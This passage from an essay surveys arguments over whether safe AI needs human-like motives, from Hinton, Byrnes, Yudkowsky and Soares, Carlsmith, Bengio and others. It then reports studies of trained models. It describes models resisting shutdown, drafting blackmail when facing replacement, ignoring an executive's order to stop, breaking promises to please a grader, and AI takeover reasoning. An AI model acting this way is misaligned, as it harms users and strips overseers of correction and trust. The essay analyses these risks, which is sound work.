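The principle supports a claim about mechanism only if some constraint, such as a limit on size, rules out the other ways of getting the same behaviour. Cao and Yamins do not claim that any task has a unique solution. They also warn that a structure may be common in nature only because of a historical accident, or because it was easiest for evolution to reach. The wiring that birds and mammals share might be an example.

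Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a version of the principle for neural networks that contain no redundant units. If two such networks have the same representation at a late layer, apart from a simple mixing and rescaling of their units, they almost always match unit by unit at the earlier layers too. Roughly, this is because a difference at an early layer would carry through to the late layer, and the networks would no longer match there.

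Another of their theorems shows why the lack of redundancy matters. Suppose two networks match in the looser sense at two neighbouring layers, and the task requires the earlier layer to use at least *m* of its *d* units. Then at least a fraction *m*/*d* of that layer's units must have an individual counterpart in the other network. If the task requires 80 units, this guarantees a match for 80% of a layer of 100 units, but for only 8% of a layer of 1,000. Real networks often have many more units than they need. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether brains and trained networks come close enough to their assumptions. The theorems also compare neural networks only with each other, so they don't rule out a program that works in an entirely different way, as Deep Blue did.

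### How far trained networks agree

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made a bolder empirical claim, that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of reality. Pictures and sentences both reflect the same world, so a network that gets good enough at predicting either should come to represent that world. The paper gave three reasons for convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and networks tend to prefer simple solutions.

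Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, and the ten captions that a language model represented most similarly to that picture's caption. They then counted how many of the ten captions belonged to the ten similar pictures. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 matches out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 matches. They left open whether this score shows strong agreement or major remaining differences.

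The result has since been disputed. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) pointed out that larger models can look more alike by chance, partly because researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. They shuffled the pairs to measure the score unrelated data would get, and corrected for it. The convergence then largely disappeared on measures of overall structure. The models still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those items are.

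*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then enlarged the comparison set from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the agreement score of one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The larger test is much harder because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are extremely close matches. Agreement stayed stable when the paper compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. But the size of the set doesn't fully explain the drop, since two vision models or two language models still agreed well in the larger set. A vision model and a language model might both recognise a car, but the vision model might match it with cars in the same pose while the language model matches its caption with others about the same make.

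In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies conflict partly because their tests differ in strictness. They also found that the correction for chance can remove a real trend, so they consider it an open question whether overall structure converges.

The newest results favour a moderate version of the hypothesis. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 language models with a vision model. Language models' scores on a test of general knowledge correlated with their agreement with the vision model, at 0.66 when the captions were detailed and accurate and at 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions. Scores on mathematics problems had no significant correlation with agreement. The highest agreement between pictures and text was a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same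 kind.

Comparisons with brains are less favourable. If harder tasks force similar solutions, better vision models should resemble the visual cortex more closely. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this was true only until models got about 70% of ImageNet right. Beyond that, more accurate models predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons less well. A defender of contravariance can answer that monkeys did not evolve to label photographs from the internet, so getting better at it need not make a network more like a monkey. This is fair, but the principle is hard to test if every mismatch can be explained as a difference in the task. The paper also found that training networks to rely on the parts of an image that people consider important brought them closer to the monkeys' neurons, so there is evidently more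 than one way to recognise images accurately.

A good match on the usual measures does not show that two systems share a mechanism. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with scans of ten people watching short videos. Several models with different designs matched the brain activity about equally well. But even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce how activity in each visual region relates to activity in the others, a pattern that is very similar from person to person.

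*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives a larger-scale example of the XOR problem. Two networks draw the same picture of a skull, but one represents it through orderly, reusable parts and the other through a tangle of fragments. The orderly network came from a website where people chose images they liked and bred new ones from them, while the other was trained in the ordinary way to reproduce the finished picture. The example shows that identical behaviour can come from very different mechanisms, but it is weak evidence about large models, because drawing one picture is an easy task and contravariance allows for such differences on easy tasks.

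These studies support convergence in broad outline but not in detail. That fits the table, where loosely stated requirements held up and detailed ones did not. Even the broad agreement may only reflect how the models were built and trained. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate people and choose designs that suit the available chips. The models also learned from pictures and text that people made. Untried designs might agree less with these models.

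### How much the record can prove

The failure of all eight claims is weaker evidence against the next claim of this kind than it seems, because people remember bold claims that turned out wrong, while few would write about a claim that some mechanism was necessary if it went on seeming true. Suppose half of all such claims are right, but people are nine times as likely to remember the wrong ones. Nine out of ten remembered claims would then be wrong, and a random list of eight of them would contain only failures 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

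People also remember claims as bolder than they were. Muehlhauser found an example in a 1970 *Life* article that quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Later accounts also exaggerated his and Papert's theorems about perceptrons.

No number of failed attempts to build F without M can confirm that F is impossible without M. Only a proof, or something close to one, could do that. Without one, the claim can be refuted or remain standing, but it is never confirmed. That alone would make a score of zero likely for claims worded this strictly.

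Whoever compiles a list of cases chooses which to include and how closely to describe each mechanism. Armstrong and colleagues note that forecasters who group past examples to predict a new one rarely justify the grouping beyond a general resemblance. The cases here share a form of argument but differ in other ways. For instance, the evidence about emotion comes mostly from injured people and card games, and nobody built a rival system to test the claim.

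The cases are also not independent. Neural networks were decisive in six of the eight, though the chess program that beat the world champion did not use one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest testing a historical pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently. If fast graphics processors and huge collections of text had arrived twenty years later, the claims about Go, grammar, symbols and planning would probably not yet have been refuted. The people making the claims also influenced one another. Muehlhauser found the same problem in a collection of published AI forecasts, about 70% of which came from three groups of people.

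A simple calculation shows how much these choices matter. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if *s* of *n* past trials succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no trials at all, this gives one half. The rule assumes that every underlying success rate was equally likely beforehand, and that the trials are independent and of the same kind. Here a success is a necessity claim that held:

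| How to score the table | Claims that held (*s*) | Cases (*n*) | Chance that the next claim holds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strictly, as first stated | 0 | 8 | 1/10 = 10% |
| Loosely, counting more abstract versions | 7 | 8 | 8/10 = 80% |
| Strictly, with the six neural network cases as one | 0 | 3 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Loosely, with the six neural network cases as one | 3 | 3 | 4/5 = 80% |

The loose score leaves out the case of understanding, because what survived of that argument was mainly a definition. The combined case in the last row counts as a success because a looser version held in five of the six.

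Reading the claims loosely rather than strictly raises the estimated success rate from 10% to 80%. Combining the neural network cases raises the strict estimate only from 10% to 20%, but makes it much less certain. Under Laplace's assumptions, eight independent failures leave a 5% chance that the true success rate is above 28%, while with three failures there is a 5% chance that it is above 53%.

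There is therefore no single base rate for necessity claims, and anyone using the record has to state first how specific the new claim is. The low figures apply to claims that name a particular mechanism, and the high figures to claims that require only a loosely described function. The high figures are also less useful, because a loose requirement gives an engineer little idea of what to build.

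The support for a claim matters more than either figure. Adding the perceptron and world-model theorems to the strict count would raise it to 3/12, or 25%, but that average would be meaningless. Proved claims hold whenever their assumptions do, and a proof about perceptrons does not make an unproved claim about grammar more likely. Bar-Hillel and many after him had shown only that people exercise a capacity in one way and that the known alternatives fail. The record counts most heavily against new claims with no better support.

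### Confidence that existing methods will be enough

Optimists have a poor record too, so the failure of these claims does not mean that whatever method is available will work. Simon set a ten-year deadline for a chess champion, and Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science by about 1978. These famous optimists were not typical of their field, however. Muehlhauser, who quotes both Minsky and Good, also reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in which only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

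The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, had better credentials than Dreyfus, who was an outsider. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the conference proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time. It was wildly inaccurate, and Dreyfus did much better.

The contravariance principle helps to explain this mistake. Any method that can do a hard task can also do an easier version of it, but many methods can do only the easier version. Early programs proved simple theorems and played passable checkers, and their designers took this as evidence that the same methods would extend to the rest of thought, but mostly they did not. By 1965, Simon had set his deadline and Dreyfus had argued that digital computers would make little headway in chess. Both were wrong, although Dreyfus's error may not have been clear until 1997.

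## The claim that safe AI needs human-like motives

Geoffrey Hinton, whose team won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, thinks people will survive superintelligent AI only if it cares about them. Others have reached similar conclusions from neuroscience or the way AI systems learn. These claims are about safety rather than ability, and nobody can fully test them until an AI is powerful enough to take control.

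### Hinton's mother and baby

Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports a talk that Hinton gave in Las Vegas that August. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An intelligent AI that acts on its own will soon develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.
2. People will not be able to keep control of something much smarter than they are by dominating it.
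3. A mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and the mother's instincts make this possible.
4. So developers should give AI maternal instincts.

Hinton called AI with maternal care for people "the only good outcome", according to Entrepreneur, though he admitted he didn't know how to build it. Taken literally, this is a strict performance claim, and a superintelligence that stayed safe without anything like maternal care would refute it. But he supported it with a single example and did not go through the other arrangements that might work. Elected leaders, for instance, direct generals and scientists who are cleverer than they are, with the help of laws, salaries and divided powers. Hinton could fairly answer that these differences in intelligence are tiny, and that a superintelligence could get around laws and do without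 a salary.

The example also fits Hinton's conclusion poorly. A baby can make its mother get up at night, but she overrules it whenever she thinks she knows better, so the relationship is a model of protection more than of control. TechCentral.ie quotes Hinton as preferring AI mothers to AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother", but many safety researchers want an AI that people can fire. Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, was also unconvinced (zhangxinyue, 2025). She wants AI that preserves people's dignity and agency, which babies have little of.

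Hinton has since put the idea more loosely. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which Hinton imagined telling an AI to reduce carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent AI might get rid of people, while a smarter one would realise that people wanted a better world to live in. He said that "maybe we're safer" if a more intelligent AI's main concern is human well-being. This version requires concern for people but no particular instinct. He also expected that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that is how to get things done.

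In October 2026 Hinton repeated the comparison with a parent and child at a festival in Tenerife. According to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People*, he asked whether a protective drive would last in an AI that could rewrite its own code. In 2025 he had suggested that most AI mothers would keep that drive because they wouldn't want people to die. That is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would also avoid changing its goal, since the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

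### Robots that can be hurt

Leonardo Christov-Moore, Antonio Damasio and colleagues made a more specific claim in *Science Robotics* in 2023. They wrote that vulnerable, fully empathic AI is "necessary" to prevent sociopathic robots. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. AI systems will make decisions that could do irreversible harm.
2. Work on artificial empathy has mostly taught machines to recognise feelings and to act out a suitable response.
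3. Someone who can read other people's feelings without being moved by them is like a psychopath.
4. To share a feeling, a system must have feelings of its own, and for that it needs something to lose, such as a body that can come to harm.

The third step uses psychopaths as evidence, but they also want money, status or excitement, which gives them reasons to exploit people. A machine that recognised distress but lacked such wants would have no similar reason to cause it. The fourth step comes from Damasio's view that feeling begins with the body's efforts to keep itself alive, which is also the basis for his idea of somatic markers.

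Making a robot vulnerable also gives it a reason to protect itself, which is the first of the subgoals that worry Hinton. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect the robot to treat harm to others somewhat like harm to itself. But people have that tendency too, and they often put themselves first when their interests conflict with someone else's.

Jana Schaich Borg and Hannah Read offered a more flexible account in 2024. They argue that empathy covers several abilities and that different uses of AI need different combinations of them, which they illustrate with three medical uses. Software that warns nurses when a patient who can't speak is in pain, for example, has to recognise pain accurately, but suffering too would not help it do so. A system that made decisions for patients without supervision might need something closer to concern. On this account, there is no single answer to whether safe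 AI needs empathy. Schaich Borg and Read were writing about useful medical tools, however, and did not address what would restrain a superintelligence.

### Byrnes on sympathy and approval

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, has made the most detailed case for borrowing from human motives. He assumes that somebody has discovered how the cortex produces intelligence, and asks what programmers should make an AI want if it learns and plans much as the human brain does.

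In Byrnes's account, the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning. The cortex builds a model of the world and learns which thoughts and actions lead to reward, while innate circuits elsewhere determine what is rewarding, such as eating when hungry. A brain-like AI would have a reward function instead of those circuits, and programmers could write any reward function they liked. Byrnes thinks this is by far their best opportunity to influence what the AI wants. He argues that a loving upbringing would not be enough, because wolves and chimpanzees raised in loving human families have sometimes attacked people, who lost limbs.

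He proposes that human social feelings come largely from four kinds of reward:

| | Towards a friend | Towards an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| How the other person feels | Sympathy: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Schadenfreude: their suffering feels good |
| How the other person feels about oneself | Approval: their admiration feels good | Provocation: annoying them feels good |

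Byrnes would probably leave out the right-hand column by making the AI regard everyone as a friend. He doesn't think an AI needs spite to stand up to bullies, since it could do so out of sympathy for their victims.

Sympathy reward alone would go wrong in a powerful AI. It creates a desire for people to feel as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, and the most efficient way to achieve this might be to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin, which few people want. Approval reward counteracts this because it leads people to respect what others want, follow social norms and take pride in being decent.

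Wanting approval has its own dangers, since an AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, or alter their brains so that they could adore it more. Byrnes sees the same problem with giving an AI a simple goal and letting it pursue that goal ruthlessly. For example, if people ask for a plan to make future AI safe, an AI that wants them to be pleased with its answer now will tell them what they want to hear, while one that wants them to be pleased in the long run has a reason to take over and change what pleases them.

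Byrnes thinks the AI must also be scrupulously honest and sincerely helpful. He believes these qualities can come only from dispositions tied to pride in one's self-image, which in people grow out of approval reward. Someone with this kind of pride can be honest when nobody is watching, or act in ways a favourite cartoon hero would approve of, without trying to manipulate the hero into approving.

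### How pride might attach to honesty

Pride can attach to almost anything, including cruelty, so Byrnes needs a way to direct it. He describes two routes to pride, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In one, Bob admires people who love wine and wants to be like them. In the other, Bob loves the taste of wine, so he comes to admire people who know about it and then takes pride in being one of them.

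Byrnes prefers to start from something like Bob's taste for wine. An AI that started from admiration for a particular person would learn what wins that person's approval, and it could learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest. An AI that disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might instead come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and be proud of doing the same. It would resemble a blunt, argumentative scholar, and its main job would be to advise people on how to deal with other, more dangerous AIs.

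He worries about several ways this could fail:

- The AI might care about too little or too much. It could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.
- Its good conduct might depend on a small chance of getting caught, and disappear once it was too powerful for anyone to catch.
- It might slowly shift social norms until they allowed the world of constant pleasure that its sympathy favoured.

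Byrnes thinks each of these problems can be avoided, but he says he hates his own plan and expects it to fail. He prefers it because the other plans he can think of seem worse.

Byrnes attaches many qualifications to this strong necessity claim. He rejects copying human instincts wholesale, because traits such as teenage angst and bloodlust would be undesirable in an AI, and because the same instincts could have different effects in a system with no human body or culture. He also recognises a second broad approach, in which designers directly control what the AI tries to do, for example by making it solve one problem without side effects. He once recommended working on both approaches, while noting that nature has no example of a mind controlled in this second way. He is now much more pessimistic about the second approach.

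His argument for pride is weaker than his argument against relying on sympathy alone. He shows that several simple goals would go wrong and says he knows no other way to get honesty. Much of his evidence about how pride works comes from examining his own honesty, and people are often mistaken about their own mental processes. He accepts that there may be a better plan, and says it would be surprising if the best one imitated biology. His claim is best understood as a report of the options he can see for one kind of AI. It doesn't apply directly to language models, which learn mostly by predicting what people have written.

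### Yudkowsky and Soares on alien drives

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, do not recommend giving AI human instincts. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that current methods would give a powerful AI drives so alien that it would kill everyone. The argument is roughly this:

1. Training selects for behaviour, not motives. Developers therefore get a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce the right behaviour in training.
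2. At least one of these drives will probably be open-ended, so that the AI could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy.
3. The future that best satisfies such drives contains nothing people value, and probably no people.
4. A superintelligence will be able to bring that future about.

They compare training with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. It gave them a taste for sugar and an interest in sex, and people later invented ice cream and condoms. These inventions showed that people had never wanted what evolution selected for.

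The third step is related to an older idea called the fragility of value, which says that a future chosen by slightly wrong values could be almost worthless. Suppose that people judge a future by multiplying its amounts of pleasure and freedom, and that there are 100 units of resources to divide between them. An equal split scores 50 × 50, or 2,500. An AI that cares only about pleasure will devote all 100 units to it if it can, which scores zero. Omitting freedom is disastrous here because the AI pursues its goal to the limit. If it had stopped at 60 units of pleasure and left 40 for freedom, the score would have been 2,400.

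Fragility depends on what is wrong with the values. An AI that cared a little about freedom and kept 10 units of it would score 900, which is well below ideal but far from worthless. Yudkowsky has said that the book doesn't rely heavily on fragility, because current methods are too crude to get as close to the right values as the examples assume.

By this argument, even sympathy and maternal care might not be enough, because an AI with slightly wrong versions of them and the power to remake the world could produce something like Byrnes's heroin drips. The claim is therefore stricter than Hinton's in one way, since on this view an AI with unlimited long-term goals needs exactly the right ones. But Yudkowsky and Soares recognise that an AI could possibly also be made safe by making it corrigible, so that it lets the people responsible for it correct it, retrain it or switch it off. They don't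 expect anyone to manage this with current methods.

Soares, Yudkowsky and colleagues showed in 2015 why corrigibility is difficult for an AI that maximizes a score. Suppose that a robot gets 10 points for finishing a job and none if someone switches it off first:

- The robot has a reason to disable the switch.
- If its designers award 15 points for being switched off, it has a reason to press the switch itself or to frighten someone into pressing it.
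- If they make both outcomes worth the same, it has no reason to do either. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working, so it might not bother to repair a broken wire.

### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his reply shortly before joining Anthropic, accepts much of this argument. He finds it plausible that AI systems will have alien motives, and he grants that an AI pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals without limit would create an almost worthless world. He also thinks the usual argument predicts that even an AI with perfect long-term goals would take over, since it could do more good by taking charge.

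Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from human concepts. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have a human-like motive in this sense, as long as it understood "paperclip" the way people do. He thinks current AI has a better chance of having such motives than the comparison with evolution suggests. Early humans had no concept of genes, so evolution could not make them want to pass their genes on. Language models do learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean early in training, although a model could know what honesty means without wanting to be honest.

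Carlsmith's main answer is that developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to go rogue, whether by seizing power or by resisting shutdown. They don't need one whose long-term goals they would trust with the whole future. He thinks the refusal to go rogue should work like a moral rule about actions. Someone who follows a rule against lying won't tell a lie now, even to avoid telling five later. Similarly, an AI with a rule against going rogue would let people switch it off, even though it could then follow no more instructions. Carlsmith suspects that corrigibility has seemed so difficult partly because researchers have imagined an AI that maximizes one consistent score over time.

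Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a strange concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If the honest AI refuses to take over because doing so would require lies, the schmonest one may well refuse too, since it only needs to classify the relevant actions the same way. Carlsmith compares this with image classifiers, which make mistakes that people don't, as adversarial examples show, but still recognise most new photographs of cats. Drawing the most cat-like image possible would be a much harder test of whether a system's concept of a cat matched the human one.

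Carlsmith also questions whether an open-ended drive would lead an AI to attempt a takeover. In his account, the choice depends on how much the AI wants power, how content it is with its best safe option, how strongly it objects to what a takeover would require, and how much it fears failure. A small desire for power is decisive only if a takeover has almost no downside for the AI. Developers can make a takeover riskier by limiting what the AI can do, at least while AI is only moderately more capable than people.

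Carlsmith is right that Yudkowsky and Soares leave a gap in their argument. They give reasons to expect strange behaviour in some situations, but strange behaviour need not be catastrophic, and Carlsmith knows of no argument that a slightly flawed refusal to go rogue would fail as badly as slightly flawed long-term goals. His comparison with image classifiers also has a gap, because a classifier doesn't search for pictures that will fool it. An AI with an ambitious goal searches for plans that work, and may find some that its rule against going rogue fails to forbid. If the rule wrongly allows one rogue plan in 1,000, and these mistakes are independent, an AI that considers ten rogue plans has a 1% chance of finding one it can use, and an AI that considers 1,000 has a 63% chance.

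Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour, and several others. People will want some AIs to pursue long-term goals, such as making money over ten years, and those goals will conflict with the rule. If the rule has too little weight, the AI will break it when enough is at stake, and if it has too much, the AI will be too cautious to be useful. Alien motives also make behaviour harder to predict, and they could lead an AI to behave well in training so that it can gain power later. Perhaps the most worrying possibility he mentions is that advanced minds tend to resist serving someone else's will.

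Despite his reply, Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange drives. He would rely on AIs with such drives only if they were of intermediate ability, and would use their help to find a safer way to build more powerful ones. His argument weakens the claim that safe AI needs human-like motives, but it does not show that alien motives are safe enough for a superintelligence.

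### An AI that only predicts

Other researchers have proposed designs that don't rely on sympathy, pride or a rule against going rogue. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, would remove the AI's goals altogether. In 2025, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions about it but would not try to change anything, so it would have no reason to seek survival or control.

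The design has two main parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose that one theory has a probability of 70% and implies that a new chemical process has a 2% chance of causing serious harm, and another has a probability of 30% and implies a 40% chance. The answer is then

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.134,

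or about 13%. A system that trusted only its favourite theory would have said 2%.

The main objection is that people want AI to do things. Anyone could ask a Scientist AI which action is most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A simple program could automate these steps, and together the program and the AI would be an agent. Companies would have strong commercial reasons to build such a system, or to ignore the proposal and build ordinary agents.

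Bengio's answer is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high. People could then use agents with doubtful motives, but the guardrail would still need a definition of harm, and the agent might look for actions that the guardrail misjudges. Bengio doesn't claim his design is the only safe one. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that with stakes this high, "we should try multiple approaches".

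### An AI that prefers a sure thing

The philosophers William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley would let an AI have selfish or strange goals but make it averse to risk. Their idea is that taking over the world is a gamble, and that people could offer a sufficiently cautious AI something safer. For example, suppose that an AI values a sum of *x* dollars at

1 − e^(−*x*/1,000).

The value rises quickly at first but never reaches 1, however large the sum:

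| Dollars | Value to the AI |
|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 3,000 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 |
| Everything in the world | just under 1 |

Suppose a risk-averse AI could attempt a takeover with a 90% chance of winning everything and a 10% chance of ending up with nothing. It values that gamble at about 0.9 and a certain payment of $3,000 at 0.95, so it would take the money. An AI that valued every dollar equally would not give up the attempt for less than 90% of everything there is. MacAskill and Thornley argue that their AI need not be lazy, because risk aversion concerns choices between gambles, not how hard an agent works for the next dollar.

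The proposal requires much less than giving an AI maternal instincts, since the AI doesn't have to care about anyone, but the payment has to be reliable. If people keep their promises only 95% of the time, no payment can be worth more than 0.95 to the AI, and it will prefer a takeover with a 99% chance of success. People therefore have to be more trustworthy as the AI becomes more powerful.

Byrnes objects that the bargain works only while people control what the AI can get. An AI that could run businesses and hold its own money would have no special reason to care about their offer. Companies could keep it confined and only ask it for advice, but they would give up most of its value, and competitors might not be so careful. The AI might also fear that a rival AI would destroy it, and decide it could defend itself better if it were free.

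A defender of the proposal replied that people could give the risk-averse AI the job of preventing dangerous AI, and it would then have no need to rebel. Byrnes answered that this would free the AI without its having to gamble, so its aversion to gambling would no longer protect anyone.

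## What trained models show and how far the record applies to safety

Bengio's predictor and the risk-averse AI are mostly proposals, but language models already work as agents, so researchers can look for human-like motives in them.

### Characters learned from text

A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, a stage called pretraining. Suppose a woman in a story asks a former colleague for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn in this way to simulate a huge range of real and fictional characters. In their view, later training, in which developers reward helpful and harmless answers, mostly picks out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant.

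The best evidence for this view is an unexpected result from 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave people. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The same code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class.

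Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what kind of character would write insecure code. Suppose the model initially treats a malicious Assistant as 1,000 times less likely than a decent one. Suppose also that a malicious Assistant would leave a security hole in half of all tasks, and a decent but careless one in 5%. Each insecure answer then makes the malicious Assistant ten times more likely relative to the decent one, so after three answers the two are equally likely. If the user asks for insecure code, both would supply it, so the answer is no evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues think training resembles this kind of updating but probably does not match it exactly.

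Research on models' internal activity supports this explanation. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they could adjust to strengthen or weaken the misaligned behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes a way to find such patterns for traits like evil and flattery, and applies it to two open models. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment is broad but uneven. A model's internal activity on a test question before the bad training partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, which suggests that the training drew on something already in the model.

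Models also express emotions that nobody seems to have trained into them. Marks and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic when playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning tends to get worse when it does. According to Blockport's *Anthropic Probed Claude AI That Planned Blackmail, Cheated*, Anthropic found a pattern it labelled "desperation" in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern grew stronger under pressure and made cheating and blackmail more likely. In one test, the model was working as an email assistant and drafted a plan to blackmail the company's chief technology officer after learning that it would soon be replaced and that he was having an affair.

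The Jerusalem Post reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios. The model may have been behaving like a desperate employee, or like an AI in a film. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic now blames internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. Both explanations trace the behaviour to human writing, but only the employee explanation involves a human motive.

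### Present, needed or imitated

If a motive is an internal state that makes certain behaviour more likely in many situations, current models probably have some human-like motives. The desperation pattern fits, because it affects what the model does as well as what it says. This doesn't show that the model feels desperate.

It is harder to say whether the motives belong to the network or only to a character it plays. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the network has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network works like an operating system, and all the goals belong to the character running on it. One experiment counts against a clean separation between network and character, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue, rather than answer, a user's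 message that offered a harmless probability exercise if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The model gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Before its later training, the same model typically gave each outcome about 50% across many versions of this test.

For safety, this matters only if the network and the character would act differently. An actor who always stays in the role of an honest person is as safe to deal with as an honest person. Marks and colleagues cannot rule out that the network might act differently from the character, and they expect that much more reinforcement learning could give models goals that do not come from any character.

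None of this can show that human-like motives are necessary, because all these models learned from human text. AlphaZero pursued a goal without having seen any human games, so an AI can be goal-directed without human characters. But AlphaZero's task never required it to treat anyone well.

A human-like character can also lack traits that developers want for safety. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a constructed scenario in which Claude reported that a new Anthropic model seemed to have failed a safety test. A fictional version of the company's chief executive reviewed the evidence and told Claude to stop, but it kept raising the alarm. Many people would admire an employee who did this, but a corrigible AI is supposed to accept correction even when it thinks it is right. Marks and colleagues note that few fictional characters are comfortable with being switched off or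 modified, and they suggest writing new ones for models to learn from.

### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the grader scores highly. A model that tries to do what its developers want will behave the same as one that tries to please the grader, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

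They worked with versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. A second copy read the reverse. The documents never described how an AI behaved, so the models had nothing to copy. Both copies then did coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They broke it this often:

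| | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it predicted the grader would reward. Even on harmless questions of coding style, the late versions followed the grader's preference over the user's more than the early ones did. In a separate example, a user asked for an odd number, but the model could see that a grader was rewarding even ones, and it ignored the user's request.

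Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. The results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, and the versions of o3 they used were not the product OpenAI released. They also found models that recognised such a conflict as a test and sided with the user because they expected a grader to reward that.

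This resembles a student who studies only what will be on the exam, except that the student wants a good grade for some further reason, such as a job or a parent's approval. The model's habit requires no such reason, because training reinforced it directly. A wish for approval also explains the habit poorly, because a grading program can't approve of anyone.

The habit may spread because it is useful almost everywhere. *Physics of RL*, a post that explores this with a simplified mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it starts out rare. Suppose that each round of training makes any strategy that helped 1% more common, and that there are 1,000 rounds:

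- If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick for that task and a habit of pleasing the grader both grow about 21,000-fold. Whichever was more common at the start stays ahead.
- If the rounds cover 100 kinds of task, each trick helps in only ten rounds and grows by about 10%. Pleasing the grader helps in all of them and still grows 21,000-fold, so it can start out 10,000 times rarer than the tricks and overtake them.

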